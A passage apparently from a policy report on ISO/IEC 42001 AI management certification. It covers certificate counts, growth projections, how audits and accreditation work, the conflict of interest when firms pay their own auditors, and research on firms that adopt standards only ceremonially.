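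The true figure is probably higher, because a list compiled from announcements misses firms that made none and probably many that made theirs in Chinese or Korean. But such a list may also include certificates from unaccredited bodies, which the ISO Survey leaves out. Public registers are little help. Tesseract Academy points out that IAF CertSearch doesn't let users list the certificates issued by a given certification body. It also searched 9,278 records from the register of UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, nine months after BSI announced its UKAS accreditation for that standard. A buyer therefore can't conclude that a supplier has no certificate just because a search doesn't find one.

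It is easier to find out which large AI companies are certified than to count all certified companies. In November 2024, AWS became the first major cloud provider to announce its certificate. It covered four services: Bedrock, with which customers build applications on AI models; Q Business, an assistant that answers questions from a company's own documents; Textract, which extracts text from scanned pages; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. It did not cover Rekognition, which can match faces and is arguably more likely to harm someone than a transcription tool. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

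AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001* says that Microsoft's certificate covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, and that the company plans to include GitHub Copilot, its tool for programmers, and several other products. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* says that IBM has a certificate for its Granite family of models, that Anthropic has held one since January 2025, and that Changi Airport in Singapore also holds one. The handbook calls Anthropic's certificate the first, but AWS had announced its own two months earlier. CEPA lists Google Cloud and OpenAI as holders without specifying which of their services the certificates cover.

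All of these companies sell AI to other businesses, as studies of the older standards would suggest. CEPA thinks the certificate is valuable to them because it gives "nervous corporate customers" evidence that an outsider has examined how the seller manages AI. Aventra says its certificate lets clients skip months of checks on a new supplier and will help companies in the region expand into tightly regulated foreign markets. Snode, a cyber defence company in Pretoria that also sells to organisations rather than to the public, was certified in July 2026. *Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance* (2026), a company statement published by ITWeb, describes it as among the first in South Africa to be certified.

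The number of certificates understates how many people use a certified service, because a few companies supply AI to many others. A single AWS certificate is relevant to every application that customers build with Bedrock, but it covers only how AWS runs Bedrock, not what customers do with it.

### How long it might take

If organisations held 400 ISO/IEC 42001 certificates at the end of 2026 and the number doubled every year, they would hold 102,400 by the end of 2034, slightly more than the 96,709 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates held in 2024.

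The starting figure is doubtful, but it affects the date far less than the growth rate does. If the true number is 1,600, the date is two years earlier, and if it is 100, the date is two years later.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Years from 400 to 96,709 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | The assumption above | 8 |
| 47% | ISO 9001 from January 1993 to the end of 1998 | 14 |
| 19% | ISO/IEC 27001 from 2006 to 2016 | 31 |

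Eight years of doubling would therefore be far faster growth than either standard had over these periods. ISO/IEC 27001 is the closer comparison because it also deals with information technology and appeals to the same sort of firm. Its certificates took about four years to double, though they started from a larger base, which is harder to double, because firms were already certified to the British standard it replaced. AI Era reports more than 100 certified organisations within 18 months of the AI standard's publication, or by mid-2025. NovelVista's figure of 350 a year later would mean the number more than tripled. Neither figure is reliable, and even if both are right, they cover only the early period, when growth is easiest.

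Certificates for ISO 45001, the workplace safety standard, rose from 11,952 in 2018 to 190,481 in 2020. A great many firms were exchanging certificates from OHSAS 18001, the older standard it replaced. AI certification can't grow this way because no firm has an older AI certificate to exchange.

The nearest equivalent is the pool of firms already certified to ISO/IEC 27001. Because the AI standard has the same layout, a firm with a working security system can reuse its document control, internal audits and management reviews. Aventra, for example, merged its AI management system with its existing security framework. If one in ten ISO/IEC 27001 holders did the same, there would be nearly 10,000 AI certificates. That could happen within a few years if large buyers started to ask for both certificates.

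The supply of auditors is also growing. By March 2026, BSI had accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from British, Dutch and American bodies. Adoption would probably speed up most if governments awarded points for the certificate in public tenders, as Peru does for anti-bribery certificates, especially in a country as large as India or Brazil. If China's authorities promoted the standard at home, the world total of certificates could rise sharply with little change elsewhere.

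Several things could slow the spread of AI management certificates. European providers of high-risk AI may prefer to spend their money on EN 18286, the standard written for the AI Act. Corporate buyers may decide that a security certificate and their own questionnaire are enough. A scandal at a prominent certified company could also convince buyers that the AI certificate isn't worth asking for.

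Doubling every year seems to me too optimistic a forecast for the whole period, and between eight and 31 years is more likely. Even then, the certificates would be very unevenly spread. Brazil, a country of more than 200 million people, has only 373 of the 96,709 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates worldwide. If AI certificates followed the same pattern, a country of Kenya's size might have a few dozen, most of them at firms that sell to foreign companies.

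## How audits work and how good they are

A customer who accepts an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is relying on an audit that may have taken only a few days. ISO sells both the standard and the two rulebooks for these audits. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to every body that certifies management systems, whether for quality, security or AI. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO published in July 2025 and sells for 159 Swiss francs, adds requirements for AI. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) reproduces much of both texts in a free checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

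### One certification from start to finish

The hypothetical phone lender first applies to a certification body. It states what it wants certified, describes its staff and sites, and names any consultant who helped it. The certification body checks that it has people competent to do the audit, then accepts or declines the application. Under ISO/IEC 42006, it must also make sure the lender's scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system.

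Before the audit, the certification body has to ask the lender whether any records, source code or raw data are too sensitive to show. If the lender withholds the code of its scoring model, the certification body decides whether it can still do an adequate audit. If it can't, it must tell the lender that the audit will not go ahead until they agree on access. It cannot order the lender to hand over the code, as a regulator could.

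The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors study the lender's documents, such as its AI policy and risk assessment, and report on whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they interview staff, watch them work and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. They might pull 20 refused applications and check whether the loan officers followed the lender's rules on overruling the score. The lender agrees the dates in advance, learns the auditors' names and can object to any of the auditors. The auditors can do part of the work remotely if the certification body has assessed the risks of doing so.

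When auditors find that the lender has broken a requirement, they record a nonconformity and the evidence for it. They aren't allowed to suggest the cause or the remedy, because that would make them consultants. If the nonconformity is major, meaning it casts doubt on whether the management system works, the lender has to fix it and the certification body has to verify the fix before issuing a certificate. If the certification body can't verify the fix within six months, it has to repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the lender's plan for a fix.

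Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to certify the lender. Auditors return at least once in each of the next two calendar years, the first time within 12 months of the decision. These surveillance audits needn't cover the whole system, but they must review internal audits, management reviews, complaints, significant changes and earlier nonconformities. In the third year, the certification body uses a fuller audit to decide whether to renew the certificate.

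If the lender persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses a surveillance audit, the certification body must suspend the certificate. Suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the lender still hasn't solved the problem, the certification body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope to exclude the parts that fail. The lender could lose certification for its scoring model but keep it for its chatbot.

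The public learns very little about what auditors find. The certification body must keep its findings confidential unless the law or a contract requires disclosure. Auditors who find an immediate and serious danger must tell the client and, if possible, the certification body, but the rules don't require them to tell any public authority. A woman whom the lender wrongly refused can complain to the certification body, which must consider whether the lender's management system is effective. The certification body, the lender and the complainant then decide together how much of the outcome to make public. According to a note in the rules, a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

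### What the auditors have to know

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for auditors that are strict for such a new field. Each auditor needs education or training equivalent to a university degree, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors must also complete 24 hours of training that covers AI management audits and gain supervised experience in other audits. The whole team must know the legal obligations that apply to AI, and its members must collectively understand bias, data quality and impact assessment. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

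By contrast, the 2024 edition of the equivalent rules for information security (ISO/IEC 27001) auditors no longer sets a fixed amount of work experience and training, according to IAF's summary of the changes. Fixed minimums are crude but easy to check, which is useful when few people have a track record as AI auditors.

Leaders of audit teams normally need experience from at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, three information security audits are enough. This exception was probably unavoidable, since there weren't enough AI audits to learn from, but it means the leader of the lender's audit may never have taken part in one.

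A year of work on AI may also do little to prepare an auditor to assess a particular model. Someone who spent it on customer service chatbots may not know that a lender's records can't show whether the people it refused would have repaid. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore requires the certification body to define the knowledge each audit needs. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria for Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) direct certification bodies to divide the field according to AI risk, complexity and the client's business, with cancer diagnosis as an example of a specialised use. But NABCB decided not to set the categories itself, so a certification body largely determines what its auditors need to know about credit scoring.

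The same rulebook prohibits certification bodies from outsourcing ISO/IEC 42001 audits to other organisations, though they may hire individual auditors. It also requires every certificate to give the version of the statement of applicability and to include a notice that the certificate doesn't authorise labels on products or services. The certificate held by Auditdata, a hearing-software company, includes both.

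### How long an audit takes

A certification body must calculate the length of an audit using a binding annex to ISO/IEC 42006. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the American audit firm Sensiba, gives a table of auditor days that it attributes to the standard. An auditor day is one auditor working for one day, so two auditors can complete ten auditor days in a five-day week.

| People whose work involves the AI | Several roles | AI producer only | AI developer, provider or user only |
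|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 16–25 | 9.5 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 26–45 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 6 |
| 86–125 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 126–175 | 17.5 | 13 | 9 |

Suppose the lender has 400 employees. Twelve build and run the scoring model, and eight work full-time on its risks, legal compliance and computer systems. Another 40 are loan officers who spend a quarter of their time using the scores. Sensiba explains that part-time involvement counts in proportion, so the loan officers count as ten people and the total is 30. The lender both builds and uses the model, so it has several roles and the table gives 11.5 auditor days. Two auditors would finish in just under six working days.

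At eight hours a day, the whole audit comes to 92 hours, including time to write the report. If the auditors spent all of it on the 38 controls in Annex A, they would have less than two and a half hours for each. In that time they could read a test report and question its author, but they probably could not rerun the test, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not require them to.

Later audits are shorter. In quality and environmental management, a surveillance audit typically takes about a third as long as the first audit, and a renewal audit about two thirds. If AI audits follow the same proportions, the lender's would take about four auditor days in each of the first two years and about eight in the third.

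The calculation also gives the lender a reason to count fewer people. If the lender left out the loan officers, its headcount would fall to 20 and the audit to 9.5 days. Sensiba lists leaving out supporting staff as a common mistake. The certification body should catch the omission, but it may be competing for the contract with others that quote fewer days.

### Who audits the auditors

Accreditation bodies are supposed to catch certification bodies that are careless or too lenient. They read a certification body's procedures, visit its offices and watch its auditors audit a client (known as witnessing). In NABCB's checklist, for example, the applicant notes which of its procedures covers each clause, and assessors mark whether it complies.

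Accreditation bodies in turn evaluate one another. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026) explains that the new association runs a single recognition arrangement, with regional groups for areas such as Africa and the Asia-Pacific organising the evaluations. Members that pass accept one another's accreditations. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". A buyer in Tokyo can therefore rely on a certificate issued under accreditation from India's NABCB without knowing anything about that body, provided the recognition covers AI management.

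Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 began in the United States and spread over the following year or so.

| Accreditation body | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ANAB (United States) | First accreditation, for Schellman | Announced 24 September 2024 |
| RvA (Netherlands) | Accreditation for BSI | Announced 9 December 2024 |
| NABCB (India) | Recognition by Asia-Pacific peers for AI management | 12 August 2025 |
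| SCC (Canada) | First accreditation, for MHM Advisory | Reported 30 September 2025 |
| UKAS (Britain) | First accreditation, for BSI | Announced 17 November 2025 |

According to a blog post by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the American accreditation body ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, a month after ISO 42001 appeared, and 15 certification bodies had applied before it accredited any for AI. Schellman, an audit firm in Florida, was the first it accredited. The Dutch accreditation body, Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), started with three certification bodies, according to its *Pilot for accreditation of certification of AI management systems under ISO 42001* (2024). BSI announced its Dutch accreditation in December 2024, and the Norwegian certification company DNV also has one.

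India's first accreditation is harder to date because APAC's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA) Certificate* (2025) gives only the day other accreditation bodies in the region recognised NABCB's work on AI management. NABCB aligned its published criteria with ISO/IEC 42006 in April 2026, eight months after that recognition. The technology firm Mphasis now holds a certificate issued by TÜV SÜD's South Asian company under NABCB accreditation, according to CRN Asia's *Mphasis achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certification for responsible AI governance*.

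BSI announced its British accreditation on 17 November 2025, so CEPA seems to be mistaken in dating it to January 2026. *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026), published that January by BMTA, a British measurement association, also seems to be mistaken in calling it the world's first for the standard. The announcement came more than a year after ANAB accredited Schellman and 11 months after BSI's own Dutch accreditation. UKAS claims only that BSI was the first to meet the requirements under the UKAS process.

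### Certificates from before accreditation

Some firms were certified before any accreditation body had checked anyone's competence to audit AI management. FM Business Daily's *LRQA expands digital trust capabilities with ISO 42001 certification training* (2025) reports that the certification company LRQA certified Emirates Health Services, a public healthcare provider, in April 2024. That was five months before ANAB's first accreditation. The American audit firm A-LIGN issued its first certificate, to the London video company Synthesia, in September 2024 and announced its accreditation in October. BSI certified KPMG Australia the month before it announced its Dutch accreditation.

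These certificates relied on the certification body's own procedures and its record with other standards. They weren't necessarily worse than later ones, since an accreditation body has to watch a real audit before it can approve a certification body, and so the first audit must come before approval. But a buyer in mid-2024 had no assurance beyond the certification body's own claim that its auditors understood AI.

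Even the first accredited certificates had a weaker basis than current ones, because ISO/IEC 42006 was not final until July 2025. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) explains that Canada's accreditation body approved MHM Advisory using a draft of the standard and then moved it to the final version. The accreditation body had also run a pilot that assessed organisations' management systems alongside their AI products. It concluded that in higher-risk settings ISO/IEC 42001 should be combined with sector rules containing criteria that auditors can test. The accreditation body's conclusion is close to what critics of ISO/IEC 42001 want.

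Unaccredited certificates persisted after accreditation became available. In its *Second call for expression of interest* (deadline June 2025), UKAS asked interested certification bodies how many non-accredited certificates they had issued and in which countries. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory warns against cheap offers from unaccredited certification bodies, and BSI refers to fears of a "wild west". Both would gain if buyers insisted on accreditation, but the warning is sensible. Without accreditation, no outsider has checked whether the auditors are competent or whether the certification body also sold policies to the client it was certifying.

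### A country with no accreditation body

A firm whose country has no recognised accreditation body can still get an accredited certificate by hiring a certification body accredited elsewhere. The German company TÜV NORD, for example, received British and Dutch accreditations in January 2026 and plans to certify companies worldwide. The lender's foreign investor would probably prefer such a certificate anyway, because it is more likely to have heard of UKAS, the British accreditation body, than of a small national body.

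This solves the investor's problem better than the country's. The lender has to pay foreign rates and perhaps airfares. The auditors may not speak the language loan officers use with customers. The accreditation body is in Britain or the Netherlands and may rarely or never watch an audit in the lender's country. If a borrower thinks the auditors were careless, she has to complain to the certification body and then to the accreditation body, which has no obligation to her government. Local firms that sell only at home may settle for a cheap unaccredited certificate, which their customers can't easily tell from an accredited one.

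Small countries can also share an accreditation body. SADCAS, based in Botswana, serves members of the Southern African Development Community that have no national accreditation body. Sharing one costs much less than setting up a national body, but the shared body would still need assessors who understand AI.

### The firm chooses the auditor and pays the bill

The main weakness of the arrangement is that the lender chooses and pays its certification body, and can replace it when the contract ends. A certification body that finds too many problems may lose the next contract to a less strict one. The opening principles of ISO/IEC 17021-1 describe the client's payment as a potential threat to impartiality, but the standard still allows it.

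Under general certification rules, a certification body can't offer management consultancy or tell clients that certification would be easier with a particular consultant. If a related company has advised a client, the certification body usually has to wait two years before certifying that client. For AI, ISO/IEC 42006 also bars the certification body from advising its clients on risk management, information security or data protection, and from carrying out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections". These rules prevent auditors from assessing their own work, but don't prevent them from being lenient with clients who pay them.

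Some national standards bodies also have a financial interest in certification. BSI publishes Britain's edition of ISO/IEC 42001 and announced plans to sell training and certification along with it. The Kenya Bureau of Standards, which helps write the country's AI code, also sells certification, so it could profit from audits. Such bodies earn more if firms believe they need a certificate, so they have less reason to point out what certificates leave out. Separate departments and accreditation by an outside body reduce this problem, but the income still goes to the same organisation.

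### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment distorts audits comes from pollution control. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to have private auditors measure their pollution every year, and the plants chose and paid those auditors.

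The sample had 473 plants. About half, picked at random, continued as before. For the others, over two years, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by honest error. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants they audited then cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

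Because the plants were assigned at random, the new arrangement as a whole must have caused the difference. The experiment can't isolate the effect of any one change, so it doesn't prove that who pays the auditor matters more than whether somebody repeats the measurement. It also took place where a regulator could punish a plant on the basis of an honest report. A country that adopted the same payment rules for AI audits without such a regulator might get more truthful reports but no change in firms' behaviour.

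ISO/IEC 42001 audits are also harder to check than emissions audits because they rely more on judgement. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions and show that the auditor's number was false. It is much harder to prove that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor was wrong to accept a superficial impact assessment. These auditors therefore have less room to fabricate results outright, but more room to be lenient in ways that are hard to detect.

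### What makes factory auditors find less

Multinational companies send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check pay, working hours and safety against a code of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) used records of nearly 17,000 of these audits, covering nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world, to study what distinguished auditors who found many violations from those who found few.

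Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Auditors also reported fewer when a member of the team had visited the supplier before, when they had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

These auditors were not randomly assigned, so other explanations are possible. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a factory may have fewer violations on a second visit because it fixed the problems found on the first. Statistical controls can only partly rule out these explanations. But the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, which did use random assignment, and together they make a strong case.

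*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a summary of the research published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that auditors with more training in auditing found significantly more violations, while those with more formal education did not. If this holds for AI, the 24 hours of audit training that ISO/IEC 42006 requires may be more useful than the university-level education it also requires. The summary also presents the results as support for rotating auditors. Neither ISO/IEC 17021-1 nor ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certification body to do this, so the same person could visit the lender every year.

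### Audits as exams

Olivier Boiral, a management professor at Université Laval, interviewed people with direct experience of ISO certification for *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (2012). He compares certified organisations to students who want the degree more than the education. These organisations put off the work until shortly before the audit, then fill in missing records and coach staff on likely questions, and some cheat. Auditors also have reasons not to fail the organisations that pay them.

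Interviews can show that this happens and how, but not how often. The rules make it easy, though, because the lender knows in advance the date, the auditors and most of what they will ask to see. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows certification bodies to visit at short notice to investigate a complaint, follow up a suspension or respond to a change, but it doesn't require routine surprise visits. Auditors also see little of how firms behave between audits.

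Announced visits still have some value. A lender that has to assemble two years of monitoring reports in two weeks may notice something it had missed, and a record of every decision the model has made is difficult to invent at short notice. But last-minute preparation probably works best for policies, minutes and training records, which make up a good part of what ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

### Breast implants and a factory fire

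The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical material, and hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality system under EU rules for medical devices. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008. It did not examine PIP's business records, which could have revealed what silicone the company was buying. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

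TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it and that its task was to assess the quality system, not the silicone. The EU court held that a certification body in this role had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or inspect business records, but must act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French courts disagreed on whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris held that it had. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors also assess the management system rather than the product.

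In September 2012, more than 250 workers died in a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, many of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. The New York Times reported in December that the factory had been certified just weeks before the fire to SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. The Italian certification body RINA had issued the certificate, relying on inspectors from a Pakistani firm. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but arson doesn't explain why auditors approved a building that workers couldn't escape.

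ISO/IEC 42006's ban on outsourcing audits would rule out an arrangement like RINA's. The two cases don't show how often certification fails, because failures that harm nobody rarely reach a court or a newspaper. Both failures involved established companies rather than disreputable certificate sellers, so accreditation and a good reputation were not enough to prevent them.

### Do the industry's safeguards meet the conflict of interest?

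Accreditation partly deals with the conflict of interest. A certification body that passes everybody risks losing its accreditation, and with it most of its business, which is a real deterrent. The accreditation body also observes some audits, a practice called witnessing, but it sees only a small sample of the auditors' work, and the auditors know when they are being watched.

Certification bodies also pay the accreditation bodies that check them. In the Dutch pilot, the three participants shared the development costs equally, and those that joined in the next two years were to pay €1,750 each. The conflict of interest is weaker at this level, at least in the EU, where each country has a single non-profit accreditation body and the law forbids these bodies to compete. A lender unhappy with a strict auditor can therefore switch much more easily than a Dutch certification body unhappy with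 its accreditation body.

A second answer is CertSearch, the IAF's database of certificates. Mandatory Document 28, published in October 2023, requires certification bodies to upload their accredited certificates. NABCB applies this rule to AI certificates too. Johnston reports in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* that certification bodies added more than 1.4 million certificates during the 12-month transition period, bringing the total to over 2.55 million from 2,335 bodies. Johnston runs the company that operates the database, but his figures are plausible because the older counts had such large gaps.

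Buyers can use the database to check whether a certificate is genuine. Subscribers also get an alert when a certificate's status changes, so a supplier can't keep showing a withdrawn certificate. The database doesn't help buyers detect lenient audits, because these produce genuine certificates that it lists as valid. It would be more useful if it also showed how many nonconformities each certification body records and how often it refuses or withdraws certificates. Buyers could then question a certification body that never fails anyone, although differences in how well prepared clients are would complicate the comparison.

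Reputation also gives certification bodies a reason to audit carefully, since they can lose customers after a scandal. But a scandal may come years after they are paid, if it comes at all, and many clients mainly want a certificate quickly and cheaply. TÜV Rheinland and RINA are both still large certification companies despite scandals over their certifications.

None of these safeguards changes who chooses and pays the auditor, so the conflict of interest remains. The remedies in the Gujarat experiment would do more, and some don't need an AI regulator. A large customer can choose and pay the auditor itself, as buyers already do in many factory audits. If its powers allowed, a central bank that licenses lenders could collect a fee from all of them, assign the auditors and have someone repeat a few audits without warning. A firm that needs no licence and sells only to the public has no such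 customer or authority to choose its auditor.

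## Certificates without changed practice

Auditors see a certified firm for only a few days a year. The rest of the time, its managers and staff decide how closely to follow the documents the auditors approved, and some barely follow them. Scholars call this ceremonial adoption, symbolic adoption or decoupling. Surveys of firms certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, suggest that between a tenth and just over a third of them do this, depending on how researchers measure it. No such survey seems to exist yet for ISO/IEC 42001.

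### A theory from 1977

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the theory in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations set up departments, job titles and procedures partly because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. Many scholars at the time assumed that the reason was efficiency. A firm with a safety department, for example, looks responsible to banks, officials and customers, and may win loans, permits and orders whether or not the department prevents accidents.

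These expected forms can get in the way of the work, since a general rule rarely suits every case. An organisation that followed all of them would waste effort, but one that openly dropped them would lose outside support. Meyer and Rowan thought that many organisations therefore keep the forms but shield daily work from them. Such organisations set vague goals, leave decisions to professionals and avoid looking closely at results. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that tried to ignore information on cure rates and schools that played down measures of what pupils had learned. This can work without anyone lying, as long as people inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone else is acting in good faith.

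### Inside a certified firm

Suppose the phone lender's foreign investor gives it six months to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The lender hires a consultant, who reuses an earlier client's AI policy, risk register and impact assessment with the names changed. Loan officers attend an hour of training and sign the attendance sheet. The lender names its head of data owner of the scoring model, but the engineers who retrain it every month never read the procedure for assessing changes. Shortly before the first surveillance audit, a compliance officer discovers that nobody has held the quarterly reviews and writes minutes for all of them. The auditor samples the minutes and finds them in order.

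Only the minutes are invented. The policy, the training session and the model's owner are real, but none of them has affected who gets a loan.

Managers can also follow the parts of a standard that suit them and quietly drop the rest. Georgiev and Georgiev (2023), in *Decoupling of a management standard*, compared 21 Bulgarian organisations certified to the 2008 edition of ISO 9001, the quality standard. Managers deliberately broke some requirements on top managers' commitment and documentation that their organisations had formally adopted and were certified as meeting. Georgiev and Georgiev present this as a way of coping with rules that are the same for every organisation, and encourage ISO to make its standards more flexible. They also caution that the pattern may be partly specific to Bulgaria.

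Some of the paperwork is little more than a formality. ISO dropped the requirement for a quality manual from the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, so a firm that ignored its manual in 2014 may have lost very little. But top managers' commitment matters in AI management because they accept the remaining risks. If a lender's managers sign without reading, nobody there has actually decided that the risk to borrowers is acceptable.

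### Enthusiasts, dissidents and ceremonial integrators

For *ISO 9000, Outside the Iron Cage* (2003), Olivier Boiral conducted nearly 50 interviews to study how employees respond to the standard, and sorted the employees into three groups. Quality enthusiasts believed in the standard and followed it faithfully. Dissidents thought their organisation was wrong to adopt it and resisted. Ceremonial integrators met the requirements on the surface but changed their work as little as possible.

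All three groups agreed that wanting to look legitimate to outsiders had been a strong reason for adopting the standard. The enthusiasts still put it into practice, so that motive doesn't determine what happens after adoption. One firm may also contain all three groups. The lender's compliance officer might be an enthusiast, its loan officers ceremonial integrators and its engineers dissidents. The management system would then work best in the compliance office and worst among the engineers, the only people able to fix the model.

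Boiral's *Corporate Greening through ISO 14001* (2007) covers nine certified Canadian organisations and distinguishes four ways of adopting the standard: ritual, decoupled, mobilised and proactive. In ritual and decoupled adoption, managers largely kept existing practices and few employees took part. Employees and production managers applied the standard and changed how they worked where adoption was mobilised or proactive. Ritual adoption occurred where outside pressure was strong and employees were little involved.

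*Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises* concludes that small Spanish firms tended to adopt the standard symbolically because of circumstances inside the firm, rather than to adapt to outside pressure. The study draws on 65 in-depth interviews with general managers, middle managers and employees at eight firms that had adopted ISO 9000.

This disagreement matters to governments. If outside pressure produces ceremonial adoption, a ministry that demands certificates in its tenders will get more of it. If the main causes are internal, such as too little time or too few skilled staff, the ministry could demand certificates and also help small suppliers use the standard properly. Interviews at eight or nine organisations can't settle which cause is more common. I suspect they often combine, when a firm gets certified to meet a customer's demand before it can run the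 system, and then never acquires the skills to put it into practice.

### How common it is

The best-known figures come from the United States and appear in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?* (Yin and Schmeidler, 2008). Yin and Schmeidler sent an online questionnaire to 3,196 holders of ISO 14001 certificates in 2005 and 2006. They asked how far managers and employees had taken part in designing the management system, and whether using it had become routine at the facility. They averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

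About 40% of facilities scored 4 or more, meaning they had largely built the standard into daily operations. About 32% scored at or below the middle of the scale, including almost 11% that had made little or no effort.

The true share of neglected systems is probably higher than 11%. Yin and Schmeidler received 421 responses, a response rate of about 13%, and a manager with a neglected system had little reason to reply. The respondents were environmental managers, who were in effect assessing their own work. Even so, one wrote that ISO 14001 "is too easy to get with little real accountability", and another described a plant that ran four management standards separately.

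Ferrón-Vílchez (2016), in *Does Symbolism Benefit Environmental and Business Performance in the Adoption of ISO 14001?*, relied less on managers' opinions of their own systems. She used data on 1,214 single-site manufacturers in seven countries, including Japan, Germany and Hungary, from a 2003 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Firms reported whether they regularly monitored solid waste, wastewater, local or regional air pollution, global pollutants such as greenhouse gases, and their use of natural resources. She classed a certified firm as a symbolic adopter if it monitored two or fewer of these five.

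| | Monitored 0–2 impacts | Monitored 3–5 impacts | Share monitoring 3–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified to ISO 14001 | 100 | 177 | 64% |
| Not certified | 443 | 495 | 53% |

By this measure, 36% of the certified firms were symbolic adopters, while more than half of the uncertified firms monitored at least three impacts. A buyer who knew only whether a firm was certified would therefore have learned fairly little about how widely it monitored its pollution.

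This measure is crude too. A factory that produces almost no wastewater has no reason to monitor it, and a firm can record its emissions every week without anyone acting on the figures. Both surveys are also about 20 years old and concern factory pollution. The range of 11% to 36% is therefore only a rough guide to what a researcher might find among firms certified for AI.

### What makes firms follow through

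Customers can make a large difference to whether certified firms follow a standard in practice. In *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2006) found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply according to what their customers wanted, whether those customers monitored them, and what sanctions they expected from customers. A parts maker has more reason to follow its own procedures if its buyer sends engineers to look around than if the buyer just files the certificate.

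This is encouraging for a country with no AI regulator, because a bank that buys AI software can monitor its supplier and cancel the contract without any new law. It helps much less with the phone lender, whose borrowers have no such leverage. The investor could monitor the lender, but would probably focus mainly on whether borrowers repay.

Ferrón-Vílchez also examined which influences were associated with real adoption. Certified firms that monitored widely were more likely to say that employees and commercial buyers influenced their environmental practices, and more likely to know of government programmes that encouraged environmental management systems. None of the influences she tested predicted symbolic adoption, but only 100 firms had adopted symbolically, so she could easily have missed an effect.

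Among firms without a certificate, those that public inspectors visited tended to monitor more widely. The visits may have prompted this monitoring. But inspectors tend to visit dirtier factories, which also have more to monitor, so the survey can't show that the visits were the cause.

Clear targets seem to help as well. ISO 14001 doesn't prescribe a level of environmental performance, so each facility decides how specific and measurable its targets are. Yin and Schmeidler found that facilities with more specific targets, which they tracked more closely, reported greater environmental improvement and attributed more of it to the certificate. They contrast ISO 14001 with Performance Track, a voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Its members had to send the agency and the public a performance report every year, and the agency could remove those that made no progress.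 The agency closed the programme in 2009, so it is weak evidence that such schemes last, but an AI standard could still require an annual public report, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not.

Firms also have to maintain their management systems after the first audit. Overall, Aravind and Christmann (2011) found no significant difference in environmental performance between facilities certified to ISO 14001 and uncertified ones. When they separated the certified facilities by quality of implementation, careful implementers did better than uncertified facilities, but weak implementers did not. Ferrón-Vílchez (2016) explains that the weak implementers were firms that had not put much time or money into maintaining and updating their systems.

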